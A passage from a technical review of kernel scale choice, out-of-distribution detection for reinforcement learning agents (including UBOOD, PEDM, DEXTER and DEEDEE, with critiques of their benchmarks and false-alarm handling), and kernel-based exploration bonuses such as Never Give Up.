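σ ≈ 1.06 · s · n^(−1/5)

where s is the standard deviation of the data and n is the number of points. The formula assumes that the data follow a normal distribution. For data with outliers, a common variant replaces s with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) divided by 1.34, if that is smaller.

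The assumption fails when the data form separate groups. Suppose 1,000 points form two equal groups centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of all the data is 5.1, so the rule gives σ = 1.36. It would give 0.31 for either group alone. The variant for outliers doesn't help, because the interquartile range is 10 and 10 / 1.34 is larger than 5.1.

The rule also makes the kernel narrower as data accumulate. For data with a standard deviation of 1, σ falls from 0.42 with 100 points to 0.07 with a million. This suits density estimation, since more data can reveal finer detail. But if an agent updated σ this way, the meaning of its kernel count would keep changing. Ten times as much experience of the same kind would multiply the count by only 6.3.

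### Choosing σ without knowing the OOD inputs

Accuracy, marginal likelihood, the median heuristic and Silverman's rule all use only familiar data, but the best σ also depends on the unfamiliar inputs. In the table above, σ = 2.83 is good enough if the OOD inputs are near position 10, which still has by far the lowest score, but it fails if they are near position 4. The data points at 1, 2 and 6 are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show whether σ = 2.83 is good enough.

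Newer methods aim at detection more directly. *When lookout sees crackle* (2026) updates lookout, an algorithm that looks for anomalies within a dataset. Lookout sets its kernel scale from the distances at which separate clusters merge as it links points that are further and further apart. It leaves each point out of its own density estimate, because with a narrow kernel the point's own kernel value of 1 would hide its isolation. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to the lowest densities and flags the points that are improbable under it. The method still relies on a general idea of what an anomaly is rather than on knowledge of particular OOD inputs.

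*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) argues for choosing a novelty detector's kernel scale by how many novelties the detector can find with it. Trying several scales on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs and keeping the one that raises the most alarms can push the share of false alarms above the intended limit, because this favours scales that raise many alarms by chance. The paper's procedure avoids this by choosing the scale from a pool of data in a way that does not depend on the order of the examples. The scale can then adapt to the unfamiliar inputs in the batch, but an agent that has to judge one state at a time has no such batch.

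Simulated experiments can avoid the problem of choosing the kernel scale σ. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) tested agents that explore by seeking high kernel uncertainty. States and actions were numbers between 0 and 1, and σ was 0.1. The researchers generated the rewards and transition probabilities from the same kernel that the agents used, so the agents had the right scale from the start. The researchers did tune the weight of the uncertainty, trying 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. The experiment is a fair test of the exploration algorithms, but it does not show how they perform with a wrong σ.

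A scale that is too small can make exploration very slow. With σ = 0.1 and visits spaced one kernel scale apart, it takes about 10 visits to cover a line of length 1 and about 100 to cover a unit square of states and actions. With σ = 0.01, the square takes about 10,000 visits. In four dimensions, as in the cart-pole task, covering the unit hypercube takes about 10,000 visits with σ = 0.1 and about 100 million with σ = 0.01.

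### The scale in random features

Methods such as SNGP approximate the RBF kernel with random cosine waves, so σ does not appear in them directly. Instead, the kernel scale is the inverse of the standard deviation of the random projection weights. If these weights have standard deviation s, the approximate kernel is

k(h, h′) ≈ exp(−s² ‖h − h′‖² / 2)

which is an RBF kernel with σ = 1/s. Larger weights make each wave oscillate faster, so two inputs don't have to be far apart before their values on the waves become unrelated. D'Angelo and Henning give a closely related formula for a very wide network with cosine units. That kernel has an additional term, but the term becomes negligible for inputs far enough from the origin.

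In their 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1.0 for SNGP on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The kernel scale is the reciprocal of this value, so the scales were 1 and 20. If the features of two photographs are 20 apart, the kernel value is 0.61 with the ImageNet setting but about 10⁻⁸⁷ with the CIFAR-10 setting. The ImageNet network has four times as many features, but that alone would only double typical distances. The rest of the twentyfold difference may reflect larger feature values in the ImageNet network, which others had trained.

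A kernel scale that is too small does more harm in SNGP than in DUQ. DUQ computes kernel values exactly, so it can still rank 10⁻²⁰ above 10⁻⁸⁷. SNGP's approximation error hides such differences, so inputs more than about three kernel scales from the data look nearly the same. Hofman and colleagues used a single scale for each dataset, so their results do not show whether a different scale would have improved SNGP's weak performance.

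### Many features and unequal spreads

Distances between inputs grow with the number of features, so σ usually has to grow too. If two inputs have d independent features with standard deviation 1, their average squared distance is 2d, and the median heuristic gives a σ of about √d. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) reports simulations in which the heuristic gave a σ of around 10 for 100 dimensions and 14 for 200.

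Those simulations concern tests of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) notes that such tests rarely detect a difference in means if σ stays constant as the dimension d grows. They do best when σ grows at least as fast as √d. However, a detector that scores a single state can't average small differences over many inputs as these tests do.

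If a network has 512 such features, the distance between two familiar inputs is typically about 32, give or take 1. At σ = 1, every kernel value is practically zero. At σ = 32, most of the values are between 0.59 and 0.63, so they differ little from one another.

DUQ divides the squared distance by the number of coordinates, n, so its σ is equivalent to a scale of σ√n in an ordinary RBF kernel. With 512 coordinates, DUQ's σ = 0.1 corresponds to 2.26. On the two-moons dataset, where n was 10, σ = 0.3 corresponds to 0.95. Copying 0.1 from DUQ into a method that doesn't divide by n would make the kernel more than twenty times too narrow with 512 coordinates.

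Features with unequal variances cause another problem. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs for Kernel and Distance based High Dimensional Two Sample Testing* (2015) shows that the √H version of the median heuristic makes σ² about twice the sum of the features' variances. A feature with a much larger variance than the others can therefore determine σ almost alone.

For example, suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and nine others have a standard deviation of 1. The variances add up to 109, so σ is about 15. A shift of five standard deviations in the large feature multiplies the kernel value by 0.003, but the same shift in a small feature multiplies it by 0.94 and would be easy to miss. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation first makes the factor 0.54 for every feature.

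This rescaling is a sensible default for the cart-pole's position, speed and angles, which have different units. However, it gives a feature that contains only slight noise as much weight as any other. DUQ's class matrices can learn a suitable weighting, but only from differences that help to separate the classes.

### Features that drift as an agent learns

A fixed σ can become outdated if the network's features grow or shrink. Doubling all distances has the same effect on the kernel as halving σ, so a score of 0.37 falls to 0.02. An agent's network keeps changing as it learns, so familiar states could start to look unfamiliar.

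The DUQ paper reports one case of such drift in an image classifier. Without a penalty on large weights, training pushed the centroids further apart with every batch. This happened because the kernel value for a wrong class is never exactly zero, so moving the centroids further apart always lowers the loss a little. The weight penalty stopped the drift.

No comparable measurement from a reinforcement learning agent appears to exist, but the growth of Q-values during training is a reason to expect drift. In the cart-pole task with a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-value is about 9.6 for an agent that can balance the pole for 10 steps and 100 for one that can balance it indefinitely. The network's output must therefore grow about tenfold as the agent improves, through larger output weights, larger features or both. If the features grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, a familiarity score of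 0.9 falls to 0.35 even if the agent has visited the state many times.

Drift can also change how a kernel count ranks states. In the earlier example, with σ fixed at 0.3, A's single neighbour at distance 0.1 gives a count of 0.95 and B's ten neighbours at distance 0.5 give 2.5, so B ranks as more familiar. If all distances double, the counts fall to 0.80 and 0.04, and A ranks as more familiar.

One remedy is to update σ regularly from recent distances, much as the exploration method Never Give Up divides distances by a running average. This corrects for uniform growth in the features, but it can also hide unfamiliar states. If the agent enters an unfamiliar region where distances are three times as large, σ gradually triples, and the new states start to score as familiar. Computing σ only from a fixed set of familiar states avoids this, as long as the agent recomputes their features with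 its current network.

Recomputing stored features matters even if the overall scale stays the same. Suppose the network swaps the roles of two features during training. Distances between states under the current network stay the same, but a state's new features may be far from the features the agent stored for it earlier. No choice of σ can correct for this, so the agent has to recompute its stored features or take them from a separate network that does not change.

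## Detecting unfamiliar states in trained agents

An agent's network stops changing when training ends, so a threshold chosen on familiar states remains valid. The remaining task is to find a score that rises when the agent encounters an unfamiliar state. The first attempts took this score from the Q-network that chose the agent's actions, without using a kernel.

### Uncertainty in the Q-network

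Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents on their small grid for 10,000 episodes, using either dropout or ten output heads, and tracked the uncertainty of the chosen actions. With ten heads, uncertainty fell during training and was always higher in the mirrored grid, where the start and target had swapped places. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes rose during training, and at some stages it was lower for unseen states than for familiar ones.

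In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) used this difference to build a detector called UBOOD. It flags a state if the uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above its average on the training data. They tested it on the grid and on a version of LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. The pad was always in the upper left during training, and for testing they moved it step by step towards the lower right.

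Detection was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of out-of-distribution states caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. On the grid, the versions with ten heads scored from 0.67 for the smallest change to 0.96 for a much larger one. On LunarLander, the best score was 0.90, for the largest change. Dropout scored between 0.02 and 0.74 on the grid and between 0.28 and 0.48 on LunarLander, with no clear relation to the size of the change. With ten heads, higher uncertainty was also associated with lower reward, so the alarm partly indicated whether the agent was failing.

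The threshold is loose. If uncertainty on familiar states follows a normal distribution, about 16% of those states lie more than one standard deviation above the average and trigger false alarms.

### Four methods on pure noise

Charpentier and colleagues set four requirements for an agent's uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains and be higher in environments very different from the one it trained in. Choosing actions by sampling from the epistemic uncertainty should also make the agent learn faster and perform better in altered environments than sampling from the aleatoric uncertainty.

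They built four versions of a deep Q-network. The first used dropout with 80 passes, the second was an ensemble of 80 networks, the third used deep kernel learning with a separate Gaussian process for each action, and the fourth was a Posterior Network with a separate density for each action. They trained each version five times on the cart-pole, on LunarLander and on Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-link arm up to a given height.

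The kernel in the main experiments was not an RBF kernel but a rational quadratic one:

k(z, z′) = (1 + ‖z − z′‖² / 2ασ²)^(−α)

The rational quadratic kernel falls off more slowly with distance than the RBF kernel. At a distance of three length scales, its value is 0.18 for α = 1, compared with 0.01 for the RBF kernel. It approaches the RBF kernel as α grows.

For the OOD test, the researchers replaced every state with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, regardless of the agent's actions. The deep kernel and the Posterior Network detected these states very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. The paper reports AUROC only as curves, without exact figures for the gap.

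A proof in the paper supports this result. Like Hein and colleagues' proof, it uses the fact that a ReLU network eventually computes a linear function along a straight line outwards. The latent features therefore also move away without limit, and the variance returns to its starting value. The proof assumes that the rows of the linear function's matrix are independent, which is impossible when a network turns the cart-pole's four numbers into 64 features, but the argument requires only that the features keep changing along the line. It applies to extreme states, not to moderately unusual ones that feature collapse could hide.

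Pure noise is an easy test because a check on the pole's angle alone would catch 79% of the noise states with no false alarms. A cart-pole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees (0.26 radians), and 79% of draws from the noise distribution exceed 0.26 in absolute value. The kernel method's success on this test is therefore less informative than the failure of an 80-network ensemble.

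That failure may occur because disagreement can grow with the size of the predicted values. If the networks typically differ by 5%, their variance is 25 for a familiar state worth 100 but only 0.25 for a state they all value at about 10, so the familiar state would look a hundred times as uncertain. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Charpentier and colleagues also tried milder changes, such as rescaling the states by random factors, disturbing the actions, and altering physical constants like gravity and pole length. The deep kernel and the Posterior Network gave higher uncertainty to most of these changes, most consistently to the rescaled states. Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect.

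Only the Posterior Network's uncertainty fell during training. Uncertainty from the deep kernel, dropout and the ensemble rose or failed to settle. The kernel method could therefore rank states at a given moment but not show how much the agent had learned, possibly because its single variance combines randomness in the rewards with lack of data. For the three methods that separate the two, sampling from the epistemic uncertainty led to faster learning than sampling from the aleatoric uncertainty, and to more reward in the altered environments.

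### Mahalanobis distance on policy features

A simpler density-style score needs no change to the agent. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a feature vector z to the average μ of the training features is

M² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, independent feature has 1, a shift of 5 gives M² = 0.25 in the first and 25 in the second. The quantity exp(−M²/2) is an RBF kernel with its own scale in each direction, and the data set all of these scales, so nobody has to choose σ.

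*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this distance to detect random, adversarial and OOD states. According to *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026), the method takes features from the policy network and fits a separate distribution for each action. This resembles using actions as classes in DUQ, but ambiguous states do less harm here because the labels aren't used to train the features. The weakness is that one action may suit two separate groups of states. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups is centred in the gap between them, so states in the gap look the most familiar.

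The 2021 framework also has a robust version, which estimates μ and Σ in a way that limits the influence of outliers, such as errors in the training data. Suppose 99 values of a feature have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a sensor fault adds one value of 100. The ordinary mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 10, so a new value of 5 is only 0.4 standard deviations from the mean instead of 5.

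The method in the 2026 paper computes a distance in a learned latent space for observations of a physical system and uses it to choose between the learned policy and a different kind of controller.

### Altered physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles. They changed the gravity, masses, lengths and forces in the cart-pole and in Pendulum, where the agent swings up a hinged rod, and added noise, blur and pixelation to the images in the video game Pong. They tested the detectors on altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

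The paper's best result is an AUROC of 0.993, the highest of five trials for an ensemble on a cart-pole with a pole four times the usual length. The ensemble's average over those trials was 0.883. DropConnect, which is similar to dropout but switches off random weights instead of units, averaged 0.880 on the same task. On Pendulum, dropout did best, with an average of 0.684 for a heavier rod, while the ensemble averaged no more than about 0.60 on either of the two altered versions. According to the text, the ensemble scored better on Pong for every type of corruption, but in the paper's own table DropConnect is ahead in 4 of 11 cases, all with weaker noise. The ensemble's clear advantage was on blurred images, where it scored up to 0.910 and DropConnect about 0.7.

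This benchmark included no kernel or density method, so it does not contradict Charpentier and colleagues on which type of method is best. The two studies do disagree about whether ensembles detect unfamiliar states at all. The kind of anomaly alone doesn't explain why an ensemble would detect a longer pole but miss noise. A longer pole leaves the early states looking normal and then makes the agent fail, whereas noise replaces every state at once, a more extreme change that should be easier to detect. The studies also trained their networks differently, and Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro chose versions that made the agent fail. Charpentier and colleagues did test their ensemble on altered gravity and pole lengths, but they reported its average uncertainty instead of an AUROC, so those results can't be compared directly.

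### Why single states hide changed dynamics

An agent in a three-state environment visits the states in the order A, B, C and then repeats the cycle. After a fault, the order becomes A, C, B, so every transition between states is new. Each state still makes up a third of the agent's experience, so the scores of single states have the same distribution before and after the fault. Every detector that scores one state at a time therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, regardless of its features or kernel.

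Real faults are rarely hidden this completely, but the agent may reach unusual states only once it is failing, as with the cart-pole under heavier gravity.

A detector can avoid the problem by scoring transitions. The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) trains several networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes its score as the smallest squared error among many sampled predictions. In the three-state example, a network that expects B after A makes a large error when C appears.

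*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on two kinds of problem. In the first, the environment was the same as in training, but the agent reached states it had rarely visited. In the second, the researchers changed physical constants such as gravity. Their own detector consists of five conditional autoencoders. Each compresses the next state into a few numbers, then uses those numbers and the current state to reconstruct it. The reconstruction is usually poor for transitions that were rare in training.

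The table gives the AUROC of their detector, of UBOOD and of PEDM. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task | Rare states: autoencoders | Rare states: UBOOD | Changed physics: autoencoders | Changed physics: UBOOD | Changed physics: PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.714 | 0.583 | 0.632 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.860 | 0.376 | 0.853 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.696 | 0.614 | 0.700 |
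| Cart-pole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.647 |

The Q-network's uncertainty detected rare states about as well as the autoencoders did, except on Ant, but it was worse than they were at detecting changed physics in all four tasks. With changed physics on Ant, it did worse than guessing, usually ranking the altered robot as more familiar than the original. The difference between its results on rare states and changed physics is the best evidence here that the kind of anomaly matters, because the same detector was tested on both. However, Prashant and colleagues ran UBOOD with dropout, the version that Sedlmeier and colleagues had found unreliable. An ensemble version might have done better on both kinds of anomaly.

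### A guarantee that does not limit false alarms

Prashant and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set their detector's error threshold. The user chooses a number δ, the procedure sorts the errors on calibration data from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector flags a transition if all five autoencoders have errors at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ for OOD transitions.

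For a guaranteed detection rate of 95%, δ is 0.05, so only the smallest 5% of calibration errors lie below the threshold. Because the calibration data are familiar transitions, a single autoencoder would flag 95% of familiar transitions too. Requiring all five autoencoders to agree lowers this to 77% if their errors are independent, but the reduction is smaller if the errors tend to rise and fall together. The paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high rate of false alarms.

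The guarantee also assumes that OOD transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones, which cannot be confirmed using familiar data alone. Even if this holds, requiring five autoencoders to agree can lower the detection rate as well as the false-alarm rate. A detector that flagged 95% of all transitions at random would meet the same guarantee. Conformal prediction is better suited to limiting false alarms. If the threshold is set so that only the largest 1% of calibration errors are flagged, a single autoencoder flags about 1% of new familiar transitions, provided they resemble the calibration data. The share of OOD transitions it catches must then be measured experimentally.

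### Anomalies that span several steps

Some anomalies are invisible even to a detector that looks at one transition at a time. Nasvytis and colleagues trained agents with random sensor noise, then changed the pattern of the noise without changing its strength. In training, each noise value was independent of the others. The altered noise followed one of two rules:

one-step correlation: Yₜ = φ · Yₜ₋₁ + new noise

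two-step correlation: Yₜ = φ · Yₜ₋₂ + new noise

A smudge on a camera lens causes errors of the first kind, because it distorts consecutive readings in similar ways. Under the second rule, neighbouring noise values are unrelated, and only values two steps apart are correlated. Each pair of consecutive readings therefore has the same noise distribution as in training, which gives a one-step detector almost no information about the change. PEDM's results on Reacher, in which a robot arm moves its tip to a target, fit this explanation. Its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.87 for one-step correlation and between 0.50 and 0.51 for two-step correlation. On the cart-pole, it was weak on both.

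Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, uses the last ten states. It treats each number in the state as a separate time series and computes 794 statistics from it, such as peaks, medians and correlations over time. It then passes these to an isolation forest, which separates data points with random cuts and tends to isolate unusual points after few cuts. DEXTER averages the forest's scores over all the numbers in the state.

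DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM and two statistical methods in 28 of 30 tests with correlated noise in the cart-pole, Acrobot and Reacher. In Prashant and colleagues' tests with randomly disturbed actions, it also beat their autoencoders in three of four tasks. But DEXTER uses a window of ten steps, so it reacts slowly to a sudden, severe fault. For five severe faults in the cart-pole, including strong disturbances of the actions and a changed body mass, PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.96 and DEXTER's 0.62. For minor versions of the same faults, PEDM averaged 0.65 and DEXTER 0.75. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

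### DEEDEE: two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. For each number in the state, DEEDEE takes the last ten readings x₁ to x₁₀ and computes their mean and

k = s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = (x₁₀ − x₁)² + … + (x₁₀ − x₉)²

DEEDEE uses an isolation forest to score the two statistics, and this is the step that compares them with training data. The abstract describes the kernel as a similarity to a summary of the training data, but in the method section, it compares the latest reading only with the nine before it, unlike the kernel in a familiarity score. DEEDEE also works on raw observations, so feature collapse does not affect it, and its results are not evidence for or against kernels on latent features.

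DEEDEE does not explain why its detector picks up correlated noise without explicitly measuring correlation. The formula for d suggests that the kernel roughly measures correlation over time. If the true signal hardly moves and the noise has variance v, the squared difference between two independent readings averages 2v, so d is about 18v. With φ = 0.95, nearby readings are more alike, and d falls to about 4v for one-step correlation and 11v for two-step correlation. If σ² is 18v, the exponential rises from about 0.37 to 0.80 and 0.54, respectively.

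The table averages the AUROCs in the paper. In the Pusher task, a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. The faults are changes to the actions, the body mass or the forces on the robot.

| Anomaly | Task | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE | DEEDEE, kernel only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise in the readings | Cart-pole | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Correlated noise in the readings | Reacher | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
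| Correlated noise in the true state | Cart-pole | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Correlated noise in the true state | Reacher | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Faults, minor and severe | Pusher | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Minor faults | Reacher | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Severe faults | Reacher | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

On correlated noise, DEEDEE's two statistics did better on average than DEXTER's 794. On the faults, DEXTER did better in 12 of 20 cases and DEEDEE in 3, with 5 ties. PEDM beat DEEDEE on 5 of the 10 Reacher faults, by as much as 0.34.

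The kernel alone was close to chance on the Reacher faults, while the mean alone averaged 0.67. A fault such as a constant push may change the arm's position but have little effect on how its recent readings relate to each other, which would explain the difference. The kernel alone did almost as well as the full method on correlated noise in Reacher's true state.

Some of the paper's summary claims are stronger than its results. According to the text, DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy readings and beat DEXTER in 7 of them. In the table, it beat PEDM in 11, and it beat DEXTER in 6 and tied in one. For two Reacher faults that change body mass, the paper lists DEXTER's scores as 0.85 and 0.88, but Nasvytis and colleagues reported 0.71 and 0.73. DEEDEE scored 0.72 on both, so it was either well behind DEXTER or about level with it, depending on which figures are right.

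DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The reduction of about 600 times given in the abstract fits the comparison with DEXTER, but the reduction against PEDM is about 110 times.

The method is fast but requires choosing a kernel scale. Aljaafari and colleagues set s to 1.5 and tuned σ on 100 separate episodes. The value of s should make no difference, because it only rescales a statistic, and an isolation forest draws its cuts between that statistic's smallest and largest values. The value of σ does matter, and they don't specify whether the tuning episodes contained anomalies. If those episodes contained the same kinds of anomalies as the test episodes, the results are better than an operator could expect for an unforeseen fault. They mention Silverman's rule as a possible way to avoid tuning.

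### Scores that drift during an episode

The tests of DEXTER and DEEDEE could inflate every AUROC in the table above, because late steps are more likely to be anomalous than early ones. An anomaly starts partway through each episode and lasts until the end, and the tests compare scores from before and after it starts.

A detector that output only the number of steps since the start of the episode would do well under this procedure. If the anomaly is equally likely to start at any point, a step a fraction t of the way through the episode is anomalous with probability t. A random anomalous step then comes later than a random familiar one with probability 5/6, so the detector would have an AUROC of about 0.83 without using any observations of the environment.

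On Pusher, DEXTER scored exactly 0.85 on seven of ten faults, and DEEDEE scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on nine. If the detectors were responding to the faults themselves, their scores would probably vary more, since the faults differ in type and severity. Drift in the detectors' outputs as the arm moves towards the object could explain the similarity. The paper doesn't report running the detectors on episodes without faults, which would show whether this drift occurs. Drift would not explain why the detectors performed differently from each other on correlated noise, since the timing was the same for all of them.

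Mittag and colleagues controlled for the time step in their benchmark by comparing each score after the start of an anomaly with scores from normal episodes at the same step. They also disturbed actions and dynamics while the agent was running, because editing a recorded episode would miss the agent's reaction to the fault. They tested eight detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, kernel density estimation, PEDM and ensemble disagreement, on a trained LunarLander agent. Several detected altered observations and sudden switches in conditions with high accuracy, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were difficult to detect.

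*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares scores at matched times. It tests whether adding the likelihood of each transition in reverse improves a detector based on the forward likelihood. The forward score alone raised alarms sooner and had a significantly better balance between correct alarms and missed anomalies, while the AUROCs did not differ significantly.

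### False alarms over an episode

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of familiar steps raises ten false alarms on average in an episode of 1,000 steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of an episode with no false alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. UBOOD's threshold of one standard deviation would give about 160 false alarms per episode. To keep the chance of any false alarm in an episode at 1%, the rate per step has to be about 1 in 100,000.

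Raising the threshold that far makes small anomalies hard to detect. If scores on familiar steps are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 requires a threshold of 4.26. When an anomaly raises the mean to 1, only about 0.055% of scores exceed that threshold, so detection takes about 1,800 steps on average.

A sequential test adds up weak evidence instead of waiting for one extreme score. The best-known example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

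Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā − slack)

Aₜ is the current score, Ā is its average on familiar data, and the slack is a small constant that pulls the sum back towards zero when nothing is wrong. With Ā = 0 and a slack of 0.5, scores of 1.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9, none of them remarkable alone, give sums of 0.7, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.9. In the example above, a threshold of about 9.7 on the sum detects the anomaly in about 20 steps instead of 1,800, with the same rate of false alarms.

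These figures assume independent scores, which DEXTER and DEEDEE do not produce. Two neighbouring windows of ten steps share nine readings, so one odd reading affects ten scores in a row and the sum climbs faster than it would if the scores were independent. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole episodes, setting the threshold so that the highest sum exceeds it in 1% of familiar episodes. With this rule, DEXTER detected correlated noise in the cart-pole's readings after 13 to 23 steps on average, and PEDM after 79 to 199. For one-step correlation in Reacher's true state, DEXTER took 194 steps or more, close to the limit recorded for episodes with no detection.

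Their published rule has two problems. During calibration, the sum can fall below zero, but the live detector resets it to zero, so it reaches the threshold more often. If the scores are independent, this roughly doubles the false alarms, from 1% of episodes to 2%. The rule also has no slack term, so random variation makes the sum wander further the longer the agent runs. A threshold calibrated on episodes of one length would give a false alarm in about 80% of runs ten times as long. An agent that runs continuously therefore needs the slack term that Mittag and colleagues include.

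Even a false-alarm rate of 1% per episode may be too high when real anomalies are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains an anomaly, a detector that catches every anomaly still raises about ten false alarms for each correct one. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and teach operators to ignore alerts.

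## Exploration bonuses and penalties for unfamiliar actions

A novelty score can do more than raise an alarm, because an agent can also learn from it. If the score enters the reward with a plus sign, the agent learns to seek out unfamiliar states. With a minus sign, it learns to avoid them:

exploring: training reward = r + β · novelty

cautious: training reward = r − λ · novelty

Suppose a robot can take a familiar route with a reward of 5 and a novelty of 0, or an unfamiliar one with an estimated reward of 4 and a novelty of 1. Adding a novelty bonus with weight β = 2 raises the unfamiliar route's value to 6, so the robot tries it and learns its actual reward. Subtracting a novelty penalty with weight λ = 2 lowers that value to 2, so the robot takes the familiar route. The bonus suits an agent that can still gather data, while the penalty suits one that learns from a fixed dataset and can't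 check its estimates.

Since the score is part of the reward, Q-values also include the novelty of later states. With a discount factor of 0.9, a novelty score of 1 ten steps away adds 0.35 to the current Q-value, so the agent will pass through familiar states to reach it.

### From visit counts to kernel counts

If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average of n of them has a standard error of 1/√n, so 1/√n is a natural bonus for a state the agent has visited n times. The bonus is 1 after one visit and 0.1 after a hundred.

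Exact counting fails when states are continuous. A cart-pole agent almost never returns to exactly the same position, speed and angles, so every state would look new forever. A kernel count n(z) gives partial credit for similar states, so it can take the place of n:

bonus = 1 / (√n(z) + c)

Here c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With an RBF kernel, four past states at a distance of one kernel scale count as 2.4 visits, which gives a bonus of about 0.64. As the kernel narrows, the kernel count approaches the exact count.

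### The bonus in Never Give Up

The best-known bonus of this kind comes from *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020). The agent keeps a memory of the states it has visited and empties it at the start of each episode. At each step, it finds the ten stored states whose features are nearest to those of the current state and adds up their kernel values.

The features come from a separate network trained to predict which action led from one observation to the next. Anything the agent cannot influence, such as passing traffic, does not help with this prediction, so training does little to make the network represent it.

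The kernel is

K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

where d is the distance between two feature vectors, d_m² is a running average of the squared distances to the nearest neighbours, and ε is a small constant. The running average adapts the kernel to each game, so nobody has to set a kernel scale in advance. Before applying the kernel, the agent subtracts 0.008 from d²/d_m² and replaces negative results with zero. Two states closer than about 9% of the typical distance therefore count as identical.

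The table works through the calculation with the constants listed for the Atari games, ε = 0.0001 and c = 0.001.

| Current state | Sum of ten kernel values | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| New, all ten neighbours at the typical distance | 0.0010 | 30.5 |
| New, all ten neighbours twice as far away | 0.00025 | 59.4 |
| Visited once before, nine other neighbours at the typical distance | 1.0009 | 1.0 |
| Visited at least ten times before | 10 | 0.32 |

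For the new state in the first row, d²/d_m² is 1, or 0.992 after the subtraction. Each kernel value is then 0.0001 / 0.9921, or about 0.0001. The square root of their sum is 0.032, and adding c gives 0.033. The bonus is the inverse, 30.5. One earlier visit to the state would reduce the bonus to about a thirtieth of that.

The kernel in Never Give Up shrinks only as the inverse square of the distance, so the bonus for new states keeps rising roughly in proportion to the distance. If the kernel were instead an RBF with a scale of a tenth of the typical distance, its value at that distance would be about 10⁻²². The sum would then be negligible next to c, and every new state would get the same bonus of about 1,000.

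The new state's bonus falls from 30.5 to 9.9 if ε is 0.001, as in the main text, instead of 0.0001, as in the list of settings. The bonus for the state with one earlier visit hardly changes. The algorithm also has a rule that sets the bonus to zero when the square root of the sum plus c exceeds 8. With ten neighbours, this quantity can't exceed 3.2, so the rule never applies, and an agent that stands still keeps earning a bonus of about 0.32 per step.

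Because the memory starts empty in each episode, a state that the agent has visited in thousands of earlier episodes can earn as large a bonus as one it has never seen. The kernel count therefore doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues reset the memory deliberately, because a bonus that fades permanently gives the agent no reason to return to a place it has not fully explored.

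The agent also uses a slower signal for lifetime novelty, which comes from random network distillation (RND). In RND, one network is trained to match the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The error is usually large on inputs unlike those seen in training. The agent converts this error into a factor between 1 and 5 and multiplies the episodic bonus by it.

A bonus that never fades would distort the final behaviour, so the agent learns 32 policies at once, with the bonus weight β ranging from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 ignores the bonus and plays for the score.

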